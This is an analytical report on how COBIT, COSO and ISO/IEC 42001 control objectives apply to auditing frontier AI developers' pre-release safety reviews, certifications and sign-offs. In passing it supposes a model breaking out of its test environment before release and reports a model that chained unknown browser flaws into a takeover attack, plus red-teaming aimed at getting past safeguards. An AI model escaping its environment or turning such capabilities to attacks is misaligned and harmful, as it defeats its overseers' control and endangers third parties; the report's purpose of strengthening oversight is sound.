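ISACA's *Defining Target Capability Levels in COBIT 2019* reproduces an example from the official design guide, in which a large manufacturer wants the lowest costs in its market. Its targets include level 4 for managing budgets and costs, level 3 for optimising resources, and level 2 for risk, quality and suppliers. These choices are reasonable for a manufacturer competing on price, but they show that a company can follow the design method correctly and still set a higher target for managing its budget than for managing risk.

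If a developer describes its strategy as innovation, the objective on managing innovation moves up the list. If it also reports a severe threat from hackers, security moves up too. This ranking makes sense for a company planning its own work, but an outside auditor who used it as audit criteria would be accepting the company's description of itself. The auditor would at least need to check the answers entered in the spreadsheet, and would probably want to see which objectives had dropped to the bottom.

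COBIT 7 keeps this approach and shortens the design process from four steps to three. Help Net Security reports two new design factors, one on organisational health and one on strategies for managing information and data. The new toolkit suggests a level for each objective based on the company's answers.

### What COBIT adds for AI

ISACA has argued for several years that COBIT's existing contents suit AI. *Unlocking AI's Potential* gives the example of a business that uses COBIT to keep a chatbot in line with its goals, the law, and its privacy and security requirements. *COBIT a Practical Guide for AI Governance* describes a real case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. ISACA identifies gaps in accuracy, accountability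 and oversight, and suggests that companies can often find guidance on such problems in existing frameworks like COBIT.

ISACA's main publication on the subject, the 2025 white paper *Leveraging COBIT for Effective AI System Governance*, maps COBIT's domains to the stages of an AI system's life and names five categories of AI risk. ISACA presents the result as a model for aligning AI projects with business strategy, allocating resources and reducing risks specific to AI.

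The paper appears to apply existing objectives without adding new ones. The mapping needs no additions because COBIT's management domains already cover planning, building, operation and monitoring. The risk categories help a company think about what might go wrong, but under the fit rating, a risk category alone counts only as a heading.

ISACA claims more in its press release for the paper, saying that a company can reduce risk by following COBIT's risk management guidelines, "ensuring that AI systems remain reliable, compliant, and ethically sound". Good risk management makes those outcomes more likely, but a company can follow every guideline and still underestimate what its model can do.

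Publications called "focus areas" can also add to COBIT by adapting its objectives to a particular topic. ISACA's *Drive innovation and value in a changing world* lists COBIT 2019 focus areas for information security, risk and DevOps (the practice of joining software development with operations). For AI, the same page lists only the white paper.

COBIT 7 goes somewhat further. Help Net Security lists changes that include AI scenarios in the risk-profile design factor, implementation methods that take account of AI, and examples of AI-related problems. These additions affect how a company describes its situation, and therefore which objectives it prioritizes. Some of the expanded activities may also apply to AI, but the list includes no new objective for it. A frontier developer that selects an AI risk scenario may therefore raise its target for managing risk, but the requirements under that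 objective will be general and much the same as a bank's.

### Guidance on testing

Earlier editions of COBIT came with instructions for auditors. The audit guidelines for the third edition set out four steps: understand the process and its risks, evaluate whether the stated controls are appropriate, test whether they work consistently, and gather evidence of what could go wrong where they do not. The *IT Assurance Guide*, published in 2007 for COBIT 4.1, attached suggested tests to the control objectives.

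For the objective on backups, for example, the auditor first checks whether the procedure covers every important system, which tests its design. The auditor then selects ten backups from the past year and has staff restore them, which gives evidence about operating effectiveness. If three will not restore, the auditor works out what the company would have lost in a real failure, because losing a customer database matters more than losing routine files.

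COBIT 2019 puts much of this into two separate objectives. Under MEA02, on the system of internal control, management monitors its controls, reviews how effective they are, runs self-assessments and reports deficiencies. This is close to COSO's principles 16 and 17. MEA04, on assurance, covers reviews by people independent of the work under review. Its practices run from checking that the reviewers are independent and qualified, through planning and scoping, to following up on recommendations. One practice covers design effectiveness and the next covers operating effectiveness, the same two tests that the PCAOB recognises.

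MEA04 is the more useful of the two for safety work because it can apply to any subject. An auditor could use it, with little change to the wording, to plan a review of the training-data filter. But it describes how to run a review, and the reviewers still need a control objective to test against, so the developer must first decide what the filter has to remove.

ISACA has put more of its recent effort into capability assessments. Its *Exploring COBIT 2019's Value for Auditors*, which advertised a webinar for auditors, named the design factors, the objectives and the capability scheme as the most relevant features. *Effective Capability and Maturity Assessment Using COBIT 2019*, also from ISACA, describes an assessment in which the assessors meet the people who run the processes, use what they learn to set the scope, and then match the company's activities to capability levels. The results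 show where each process stands, and ISACA also recommends using them to compare progress with goals and to benchmark.

Auditors who want ready-made tests have to look outside COBIT. ISACA publishes an audit programme for DevOps and a separate Sarbanes-Oxley guide that still uses the older term "control objectives" for IT. For AI, it publishes the Artificial Intelligence Audit Toolkit, a library of controls for assessing AI systems. ISACA's *Six Reasons to Leverage COBIT for AI Systems Governance* lists the toolkit as a resource "in addition to COBIT", and auditors should treat it as separate, because a company that adopts COBIT does not thereby agree to meet the toolkit's controls.

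ISACA also updated its professional standards for IT auditors in 2026, and says the new edition has a wider scope to deal better with emerging technologies. These standards govern auditors' conduct and do not specify what the developer's controls should achieve.

An earlier ISACA paper, *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, showed how to build an audit plan for AI from COBIT 2019. ISACA's *Empower Auditors to Think Big Picture on AI* summarises it with approval and suggests leaving the technical details to technologists. This is sensible advice for checking whether a shop's recommendation system serves the business, but poor advice for auditing a pathogen filter, because the most serious weakness may be a technical detail, such as the filter only recognising English.

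### Why a capability level does not show that a control worked

Suppose an assessor rates the developer's data management at level 4. The assessor has read the written procedure, confirmed in interviews that every team knows it, and found the monthly reports on the filter's performance in order. But an engineer had trained a model on a dataset that never went through the filter. An auditor testing operating effectiveness would have found this by comparing the list of datasets used in training with the filter's logs.

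The assessor could still be right. A capability level describes how well a company has organised a process, which may include dozens of activities. The auditor's finding concerns whether one control operated every time it should have. The control objective here might be "The company trains models only on text that has passed the filter", and training on a single unfiltered dataset would breach it.

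The scoring also leaves room for gaps. Under COBIT 2019, a company can count a level as "fully" achieved with a score above 85%. An assessor who finds 18 of 20 expected activities gives a score of 90%, even if one of the missing two is the check that nobody has bypassed the filter. Some assessors also average their results into a decimal, such as 3.14 for an organisation's data management, and an average can stay high while the one practice that matters for safety is at level 1.

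A process can also be rated at a low level even though its control works. A team of five might filter every dataset by habit, with no written procedure or metrics, and the logs might show that it never missed one. The control would have worked all year, but the assessor could still reasonably give the process a 2. The team would have little assurance that the habit would survive if two of the five left.

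A capability level is useful evidence about this kind of durability. It can also help an auditor decide where to look first and how many records to examine, because a control inside a well-run process is less likely to have lapsed unnoticed. This saves a lot of work with thousands of datasets, but little with major model releases, which are few enough to examine one by one.

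## What does Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 ask for?

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of the three catalogues written specifically for AI, and the only one a company can be certified against. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, and companies still certify against that first edition. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, so the first regular review would fall in 2028.

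ISO's *Information technology* (2023), the text of the standard, sets requirements for a "management system", meaning the connected parts of an organisation that set its policies and objectives and the processes for achieving them. It shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with older management system standards such as ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. These standards cover how an organisation runs itself, not the products it makes. A factory with an ISO 9001 certificate has an organised way of meeting its own quality targets, but it may still make poor products.

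### Requirements, controls and guidance

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, and a company that claims to conform must meet all of them. It has to decide which activities its AI management system covers, adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, provide competent people, carry out its plans, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives in about four pages. Annex B takes another 25 pages to explain how to implement them and uses matching numbers, so B.5.2 is the guidance for A.5.2.

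| Objective | Controls | What the controls cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A.2 Policies | 3 | The AI policy, its fit with other policies, and its review |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles and responsibilities; reporting of concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of the data, tools, computing power and people that AI systems need |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | The assessment process, its documentation, and effects on individuals, groups and societies |
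| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Responsible development, specification, design records, verification and validation, deployment, monitoring, technical documentation and event logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Development data, and how the company acquires, checks, traces and prepares it |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | User documentation, reports from outsiders, communication of incidents, and other information |
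| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Processes and objectives for responsible use, and keeping to the intended use |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Division of responsibilities, suppliers and customers |

ISO sells the standard, and some free websites list its controls incorrectly. Bastion, a compliance company, wrongly counts 39 controls. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* titles A.2.3 "AI roles and responsibilities", but that control is about aligning the AI policy with the organisation's other policies. A more reliable free source is a crosswalk by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which matches the standard's final draft to NIST's framework for managing AI risk. It also has a few errors, such as a row that labels the AI policy "Customers".

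Both annexes are "normative", which usually means binding, but a company does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It has to compare its own controls with Annex A and consider the guidance in Annex B. The University of Edinburgh lecture *Implementation of 42001* points out that most of Annex B uses "should", and that the life-cycle controls set process requirements but "leave many details undefined". Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page goes further and tells customers that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls.

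Annex A's objectives are also broader than an auditor would like. For example, the objective for A.5 is to assess the effects of AI systems on people and societies throughout the systems' life. A note to clause 6.1.3 says that control objectives are "implicitly included in the controls chosen". As with COSO's paper on generative AI, an auditor will often have to work out what a control is meant to achieve before judging its design.

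### How a company chooses its controls

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Customers want to use it to fix their own programs, but criminals could use it to break into other people's.

The developer first needs risk criteria, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Clause 6.1.1 requires a company to have such criteria but leaves their content up to it. This developer might decide not to accept a realistic chance of an untrained person using the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

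The company then assesses the risk under clause 6.1.2 by estimating what criminal use would do to the company, individuals and societies, judging how likely this is, and comparing the result with its criteria. The process must be able to produce consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. An auditor could test this by having two teams assess the same model separately.

If the risk is too high, the developer decides how to treat it and which controls it needs. It might offer the full model only to vetted customers and monitor their use for signs of an attack. Only then does it use Annex A, to check whether it has missed anything. When it reads A.6.2.8, on event logs, it realises that its monitoring system deletes everything after a day, too soon for any investigation, so it adds a control on keeping the logs.

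Annex A has no control on vetting customers, so the developer keeps its own. ISO states that the list is not exhaustive, and a company may design additional controls or take them from other sources. The developer could therefore also add the sign-off from the first section, in which a reviewer from outside the model's team checks every required evaluation.

A company lists its necessary controls in a Statement of Applicability and justifies what it has included and excluded. It can exclude a control because the risk assessment found no need for it, or because no law or other outside rule requires it. A shop that only uses a chatbot it bought might leave out A.7.2, on data for developing AI systems. A frontier developer does nearly everything that Annex A covers, so it would find few exclusions easy to defend. However, the standard also allows exclusions for specific AI systems, so an auditor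 should check whether the developer has exempted models that only its own staff use.

The Statement of Applicability is a good place to look for weak implementation. In *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, Matt Davies of SureCloud reports that he regularly sees a strong AI policy alongside a statement that marks half of Annex A "not applicable" without evidence. SureCloud sells compliance software and so profits from such problems, but this one is easy to check.

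Finally, the developer writes a treatment plan, and "designated management" approves it and accepts the remaining risk. ISO does not require these managers to be independent of the launch, so management override is a problem here too.

This method makes the choice of controls depend heavily on the risk assessment. If the developer underestimates what its model can do, it can justify leaving out controls it needs. Its Statement of Applicability will then agree with its risk assessment, and an auditor who only compares the two documents will find nothing wrong.

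### Assessing the effects on other people

COSO and COBIT start from the company's objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 partly does the same, since it requires the company to identify risks that help or hinder its AI objectives. But it also requires the company to assess what its AI systems could do to people outside the company, whether or not this affects the company's own goals. Neither COSO nor COBIT has an equivalent requirement.

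Clause 6.1.4 contains this requirement, and four controls in Annex A support it. Under A.5.2 the company sets up a process for impact assessment, and under A.5.3 it documents and keeps the results. A.5.4 covers effects on individuals and groups. For the model that finds security flaws, those affected might include patients whose medical records a thief could steal and small firms that cannot repair their software quickly. A.5.5 covers effects on societies, such as a wave of attacks that closes hospitals across a region.

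The assessment must cover the system's deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse", and take account of the technical and social setting and the countries where the company deploys the system. Including foreseeable misuse is valuable for safety work because it means a developer can't assess only what honest customers will do. A developer that excludes A.5.5 from its Statement of Applicability must still consider the consequences for societies under clause 6.1.4.

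An assessment can meet all these requirements and still give an auditor little information about catastrophic risks. NIST's crosswalk links A.5.5 to fairness, environmental effects, transparency and several other subjects. A developer could write twenty careful pages on bias and electricity use and one paragraph on cyberattacks, and clause 6.1.4 does not specify whether that paragraph is enough. ISO notes that a company may require separate assessments for fields such as safety or security, but this is optional.

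The requirement also fits some harms better than others. Using a released model to attack a hospital is clearly misuse. A model that breaks out of its test environment before release is harder to place, because nobody has deployed or misused it. A careful developer would still include this case, since the company's process must also consider the consequences of "development", but the more detailed wording points towards harms after release.

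The company must consider a severe result in its risk assessment and compare that assessment with criteria it wrote itself, but the result alone does not stop a release. If the criteria allow a serious harm because the company thinks it unlikely, the company can document the harm, have managers accept the risk, and release the model while conforming to the standard.

Another common weakness, described by SureCloud, is that companies assess impact once, during design, and don't reassess it when something important changes. Frontier developers retrain their models and connect them to new tools, so an old assessment may not describe the current system. An auditor can check for this by comparing the date of the latest assessment with the dates of those changes. Some of the companies SureCloud describes also assess the impact on individual users but not on society.

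In May 2025, ISO and IEC published a separate guide to impact assessment, ISO/IEC 42005. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) covers how to carry out an assessment, when in a system's life to do so, what to document, and how to connect the assessment with the company's risk management. An auditor could use it as a benchmark for a developer's method. The guide adds no requirements to ISO/IEC 42001, and it is written for organisations of every size and type, so a developer would still have to decide for itself what level of help with a cyberattack is unacceptable.

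### Internal audits and certification audits

Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals. Like audits under the same clause in ISO's other management system standards, they check whether the company's system meets the standard and the company's own requirements, and whether staff have put the system into practice and kept it working. The company plans the audits' frequency, methods and scope, and must choose auditors who can be objective, who may be outsiders. The clause sets no sample sizes and, unlike the PCAOB's standards, does not rank evidence.

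ISO defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. Checking that activities were carried out is close to the test of operating effectiveness. Checking results goes further, because a control can run on schedule and achieve little. ISO notes in its definition of a control that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. If the developer planned to keep criminals away from its flaw-finding model, an auditor should ask both whether staff filled in the vetting forms and whether any criminals got through the vetting.

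To get a certificate, the company hires an independent certification body, which audits it in two stages. At stage 1 the auditors mostly read documents and judge whether the company is ready. According to Davies, they begin with the Statement of Applicability. At stage 2 they examine practice through interviews, observation and samples of records. If the company's statement includes a control on keeping event logs, the auditors might ask for the logs from several dates. They record any unmet requirement as a "nonconformity", and the company has to correct both the failure and its cause.

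Certificates usually last three years, with smaller "surveillance" audits in between. For example, the certifier EY CertifyPoint (2026) certified Google Cloud's quality management system under ISO 9001 for a cycle that ends in June 2027, subject to surveillance audits. The previous cycle ended in June 2024.

Certifiers, rather than ISO, inspect companies and award certificates, and national accreditation bodies decide which certifiers are competent to do so. IBM reports that ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, Schellman, in 2024. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the British body did not accredit its first, the British Standards Institution (BSI), until January 2026. BSI has since obtained ANAB's accreditation too.

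ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, supplements the general rules for certification bodies with rules for auditing AI management systems, including the competence that auditors need. This is a sensible response to Schuett's worry about auditors' competence. But the certifiers it covers also serve hospitals, banks and shops, and an auditor who is competent to examine those organisations may still be unable to judge an AI company's capability evaluation.

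### What a certificate attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that the certifier judged the company's management system to meet the standard's requirements within a stated scope. It does not certify any model as safe. CEPA notes, for example, that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude, or that Gemini is free of bias. The certificate does give customers evidence that an outsider has examined how the company manages AI. It does not replace compliance with the EU's AI Act, for which European bodies are writing separate standards.

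Certifiers can state the limits of certification more bluntly than the companies they certify. On an earlier issue of Google's ISO 9001 certificate, EY CertifyPoint states that the certificate is "not meant to express any form of assurance" on the organisation's performance, because the assessment covers only samples. The disclaimer concerns quality management, but ISO/IEC 42001 audits also rely on samples.

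The period the auditors examined also matters. IBM obtained a certificate for its Granite language models in under three months, with no nonconformities. IBM presents this as a sign of mature governance, which it may be, but auditors cannot observe a year of controls operating in so short a process. For earlier periods, they can only sample whatever records the company has.

OpenAI's *Trust Portal* states that the company's latest report under SOC 2 Type 2, an American scheme for examining controls over matters such as security and privacy, covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, so readers know which twelve months the auditors tested. An ISO certificate gives the dates between which it is valid, but these don't show how many past releases or incidents the auditors looked at.

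### Which frontier developers hold certificates

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all claim certification, but they describe its scope in different ways.

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier laboratories to have one. Schellman, which ANAB accredits, issued it. The announcement gives the scope only as "our AI management system". Anthropic's help article on commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, lists the certificate and sends users of consumer products to a different article. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has included the certification since October 2025.

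Anthropic's announcement also claims that the certificate validates a "comprehensive framework" for managing risks, and names "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the key elements. The certificate is good evidence that Anthropic has processes for testing and monitoring, but weaker evidence that the testing is rigorous, because neither Annex A nor the rest of the standard specifies how hard a developer must look for a dangerous capability.

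OpenAI gives the most informative scope. Its *Security & privacy* page describes a management system that covers its models and its products for consumers and businesses, and lists the company as both a producer and a provider of AI. In ISO's vocabulary, producers include people who develop, test and evaluate AI systems, while providers supply products and services. On its face, the scope therefore covers the development and testing of OpenAI's models as well as their sale. It is less clear whether it covers a model that OpenAI uses internally and has not yet turned into a product.

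OpenAI's evidence for the certificate itself is weaker. The page displays an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge but gives neither a date nor a certifier, and beside it OpenAI says only that it "maintains" a management system under the standard. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a product-by-product table from July, has columns for SOC 2 and for two ISO standards on security and privacy, but none for ISO/IEC 42001. CEPA, however, counts OpenAI among the certificate holders. A customer who needs to rely on the certification should ask OpenAI for the certificate.

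Google Cloud announced its certification on 18 December 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 existed (Manfra, 2024). It lists the certified products as Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. The list does not mention Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models and decides whether they have crossed a capability threshold, so it is unclear from the list whether those decisions fall within the certified system.

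CEPA names three other holders: Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and IBM. Meta and xAI are not on its list, though the list may be incomplete. Microsoft holds a certificate from the certifier Mastermind for two of its Copilot products (Microsoft, 2025). According to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, it has another for Azure AI Foundry Models, through which it sells access to models, including OpenAI's. That certificate concerns Microsoft's management of the service, so it is not evidence of how OpenAI evaluated its models before Microsoft received them.

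Scope matters because the company chooses which parts of its business the management system covers. Clause 4.3 requires it to consider its circumstances and the needs of interested parties, but not to include the whole business. If the system covers only one division, "top management" under ISO's definition means the people who run that division. The certified system could then meet every leadership requirement without covering the chief executive, who decides whether to release a new model.

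An auditor relying on a developer's certificate should therefore read its scope statement first and then the Statement of Applicability. The scope statement shows whether the management system covers the people who run evaluations and approve releases. The Statement of Applicability shows whether the developer has added any controls for those decisions beyond the 38 in Annex A. ISO requires companies to make their necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so an outsider may have to ask for the Statement of Applicability and may not get it.

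## Which of these objectives fit the safety review before a model is released?

An auditor would read the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before opening any catalogue of control objectives, because the frameworks show what each company has promised to do before a release.

### How the developers decide

Anthropic's main safety document is the Risk Report, which covers all the company's public models and some internal ones. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, internal experts draft the report, and other staff and usually some outside experts criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether release plans can go ahead. They share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,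 a body of trustees that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The policy does not specify what happens if the two decision-makers disagree.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with every release. A model released between reports needs its own published analysis only if Anthropic determines that it is significantly more capable than the models whose risks Anthropic has already publicly analysed. An auditor who looked for a Risk Report for every release would therefore be testing a commitment Anthropic never made. It would make more sense to look for the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval and, whenever Anthropic decided that a new model did not need its own analysis, the reasoning for that decision.

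OpenAI ties its rules more closely to individual models. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company cannot release a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, it must also have such safeguards in place during development. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, can recommend approving the release, doing more evaluation or strengthening the protections. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

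In May, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as its foundation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI has apparently not yet published the result. A later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026), says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. However, the post says only that determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. An auditor can't fail a company for skipping an optional step, so it matters whether the new framework will make the group's review compulsory.

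Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before its first external deployment. If the model has reached one of the thresholds in version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff also assess the risk that remains after safeguards, with a safety case for the more serious thresholds. "The appropriate governance function" must find that risk acceptable before release, but the framework does not name this function. Google (2026) reports that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. This forum is probably the governance function or closely connected to it.

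*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the framework's governance section "thin". An auditor would probably agree, since nobody can check whether the right people approved a release without knowing whose approval was required. Google presumably has internal documents that name these people.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
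| Evidence | Risk Report, or a separate analysis of a significantly more capable model | Capability results, tests of safeguards, safety cases | Capability assessment; above a threshold, an assessment of remaining risk, sometimes with a safety case |
| Reviewers | Internal experts and other staff, usually with outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, with outsiders where appropriate |
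| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee | An unnamed governance function; the Launch Review forum approves launches |
| Possible outcomes | Go ahead or delay; the policy has no fixed list | Approve or reject, perhaps after more evaluation or stronger protections | Accept the remaining risk, or hold the model until it is acceptable |

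The companies also differ in how they treat competitors' models. If a rival already sells an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind's reviewers can count this as a reason to think their own release adds little risk. Anthropic can make the same argument, but if it is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This rule is useful to an auditor, who can check the report for the argument and then look for the two approvals.

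### Five objectives for a release

The developers don't write their rules as control objectives. The five objectives in the table cover most of what could go wrong between the last evaluation and the launch. Each cell gives the nearest catalogue entry and its fit rating.

| Control objective | COBIT 2019 | COSO | ISO/IEC 42001 Annex A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company releases no model before reviewers have gone through every required report. | BAI07, acceptance tests: fits after rewording | Principle 12: gives a heading only | A.6.2.5: fits after rewording |
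| The version that reaches customers is the version the reviewers approved. | BAI07, promotion to production: fits after rewording | Principle 11: gives a heading only | A.6.2.5: gives a heading only |
| The reviewers are competent and separate from the people who built the model. | BAI07, acceptance tests: gives a heading only | Principles 10 and 12: fits after rewording | A.4.6: gives a heading only |
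| The company meets every condition of the approval before launch. | BAI07, acceptance tests: fits after rewording | Principle 12: gives a heading only | A.6.2.5: fits as written |
| Someone with the authority to do so approves any exception in writing before launch. | BAI06, emergency changes: gives a heading only | Principles 10 and 12: give a heading only | Absent |

**Complete evidence.** COBIT's BAI07 covers accepting a change to a company's technology and putting it into service. It includes running acceptance tests under an agreed plan and evaluating the results before the change goes live. This is a usable objective once the nouns are changed to fit a model release. ISO/IEC 42001's A.6.2.5 requires a company to document a deployment plan and ensure that appropriate requirements are met before deployment. Under Annex B, these might include passing tests and obtaining management sign-offs,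 so this objective also needs only a change of wording. COSO's principle 12 calls for policies that set expectations but doesn't specify the expectations, so the auditor has to find or write them.

These objectives all depend on the company's own list of required reports. If the list doesn't require a test for network intrusion, a release without one still passes under every catalogue.

BAI07 also covers promotion to production, when the accepted version goes into live use. With ordinary software, an engineer can check this step by comparing a digital fingerprint of the approved file with that of the live one. With an AI model, the same check can miss important changes, because the model's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, its filters and the tools it can use. If someone switched the filters off, the fingerprint of the model file would still match. The reworded objective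 therefore has to define "version" to include the instructions, filters and tools as well as the model file. Annex B notes that a company may deploy a model separately from the surrounding software, but it does not call for a check that both match what reviewers approved.

Developers also update models after release, and few of them would put every small update through a full review. For ordinary changes, COBIT's BAI06 lets a company pre-approve those that are frequent and low-risk. But ten model updates, each too minor to review, could add up to a much more capable model. Google DeepMind sensibly addresses this by comparing each new version with the last one that had a full capability assessment, rather than with the previous update. An auditor could check a sample of these comparisons, and would want to see a few where staff decided a new assessment was necessary.

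Of the three, COSO best covers the need for competent reviewers who are separate from the people who built the model. Under principle 10, management should separate incompatible duties, such as entering a payment and approving it, and under principle 12, competent people with enough authority should perform the controls. To apply this to the safety review, an auditor only needs to replace the payment with a model release. COBIT includes independent testing, but under BAI06 business owners and technical staff give approval, and at a developer these could easily be the people who built the model. ISO/IEC 42001 control A.4.6 requires a company to document the skills of the people who work on its AI systems, but it doesn't cover separation of duties.

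Even COSO's rule does not cover the chief executive. A safety group can be fully separate from the builders and give an honest recommendation, but the chief executive is in charge of both. At OpenAI, the most informative record would show the Safety Advisory Group advising against a release and leadership going ahead. If no such record exists after several years, either the group and leadership have always agreed or the group has learned not to object, and an auditor would need interviews to find out which.

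When reviewers approve a model on conditions, ISO/IEC 42001's A.6.2.5 fits those that must be met before launch. For example, if the model's filter must first block 95% of test attacks, the company can write this into its deployment plan, and A.6.2.5 applies without adaptation. It fits less well when a condition continues after launch, such as restricting a feature to vetted customers, because it covers only the period up to deployment. COBIT's BAI07 extends past launch with a post-implementation review that compares what happened with what the company expected. Companies normally use this review to check whether a new system has delivered its benefits, so an auditor would have to redirect it to whether the safeguards performed as the approval assumed.

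**Exceptions.** The emergency procedure in BAI06 is unsuitable for a model release because it allows full authorisation to come after the change. An engineer can repair a bank's crashed payment system with preliminary approval and get full authorisation later. Applied to a model, the same rule would let a developer release it now and get authorisation next week, when customers may already have misused it. The auditor therefore has to write a new requirement that puts full authorisation before release. COSO calls for the company to decide who is responsible for a control, but not who may waive it.

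Google DeepMind's framework has a better rule for exceptions. The company may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. This gives the exception a reason, limits and an approver, though an auditor would still need the approver's name.

### One sign-off, tested three ways

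Suppose a developer's release committee signs a form before each launch stating that it has reviewed four required reports, on dangerous capabilities, safeguards, security and alignment (whether the model does what its developers and users intend). The company launched nine models this year and has nine signed forms. Before the sixth launch, the safeguards team was running late and emailed the committee's chair that early results looked good. The chair signed, and the team never finished the report.

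An auditor working from COSO would probably borrow the PCAOB's detailed steps. The auditor starts with what could go wrong, which here is the release of a model with weak safeguards, and then follows one launch from beginning to end. The sign-off form has one signature line for all the reports. This is a weakness in design, because the chair can sign for four reports after receiving three.

The auditor tests operating effectiveness by repeating the committee's check on all nine files, since there are so few, and discovers that the report is missing. An auditor who only inspected the forms would have passed all nine files.

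COBIT offers two routes. One is a capability assessment, in which the assessor interviews the committee, reads the release procedure and matches the company's activities to those under BAI07. Because the procedure is clear, every team follows it and the forms are all there, the assessor may well rate the process at level 3 without opening the sixth file. A company at level 4 would be more likely to find the gap itself, because it would be measuring the process and someone might notice that only eight of nine files were complete.

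The other route is a review under MEA04, the objective on assurance, which finds the gap if the reviewers open all nine files. They can also ask why the post-implementation review under BAI07 missed it after the launch, which may expose a second failed control.

An ISO certification auditor begins with the Statement of Applicability, sees that the company has included A.6.2.5, and asks for the records of some recent launches. If the auditor picks three of the nine launches at random, the chance of including the sixth is one in three, and if the auditor picks two, it is two in nine. If the auditor finds the gap, it is a nonconformity, and the company must consider whether the same thing has happened elsewhere, which should lead it to check the other eight files.

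| Approach | Does it find the gap? | What the report would probably conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COSO, with the PCAOB's steps | Yes, if the auditor opens all nine files | "The sign-off did not operate effectively. The committee approved one of nine releases without a required report, and the form's design allowed this." |
| COBIT capability assessment | Probably not | "Change acceptance is at level 3. We recommend that the company measure how complete its release files are." |
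| COBIT review under MEA04 | Yes, if the reviewers open all nine files | "The control failed once in nine releases, and the post-implementation review missed the failure." |
| ISO certification audit, three launches sampled | One chance in three | If found: "Nonconformity. The company did not meet its own release requirements for one model." If not: no finding. |

The catalogues do not define how serious this failure is. A certifier would probably treat a single lapse as minor, and the company would keep its certificate if it had a credible plan to fix the problem. Under COSO, the company's own management and board would decide how serious the failure is.

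The failure is worse than it appears from the count, because the email shows that the chair knew the report was missing and signed anyway. A better form would help a chair who overlooks a missing report, but it would not have prevented this. An auditor should report this as management override and search the committee's correspondence for other late reports.

The most useful test of the pre-release safety review would take its objective from COBIT's BAI07 and its methods from the PCAOB. It would also follow ISO/IEC 42001's rule on looking for the same failure elsewhere.

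### GPT-6 Astra: approved with restrictions

Two release decisions that OpenAI made in September 2026 test the mapping. The first concerned GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited this evidence and the Hugging Face breach as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards.

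On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. Among other things, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. The announcement also said the safeguards were sufficient for release. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. Defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI released the model two days later, with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened.

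On paper, this follows the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI identified the threshold, delayed the model, added safeguards and attached a condition to the release. An auditor would still have questions under each objective.

The 1 September announcement says OpenAI was still "performing a new wave of red-teaming", in which testers try to get past the safeguards. This testing may have gone beyond what the review required, or the company may have judged the safeguards sufficient before a required test was complete. The list of required reports would show which, but it is not public.

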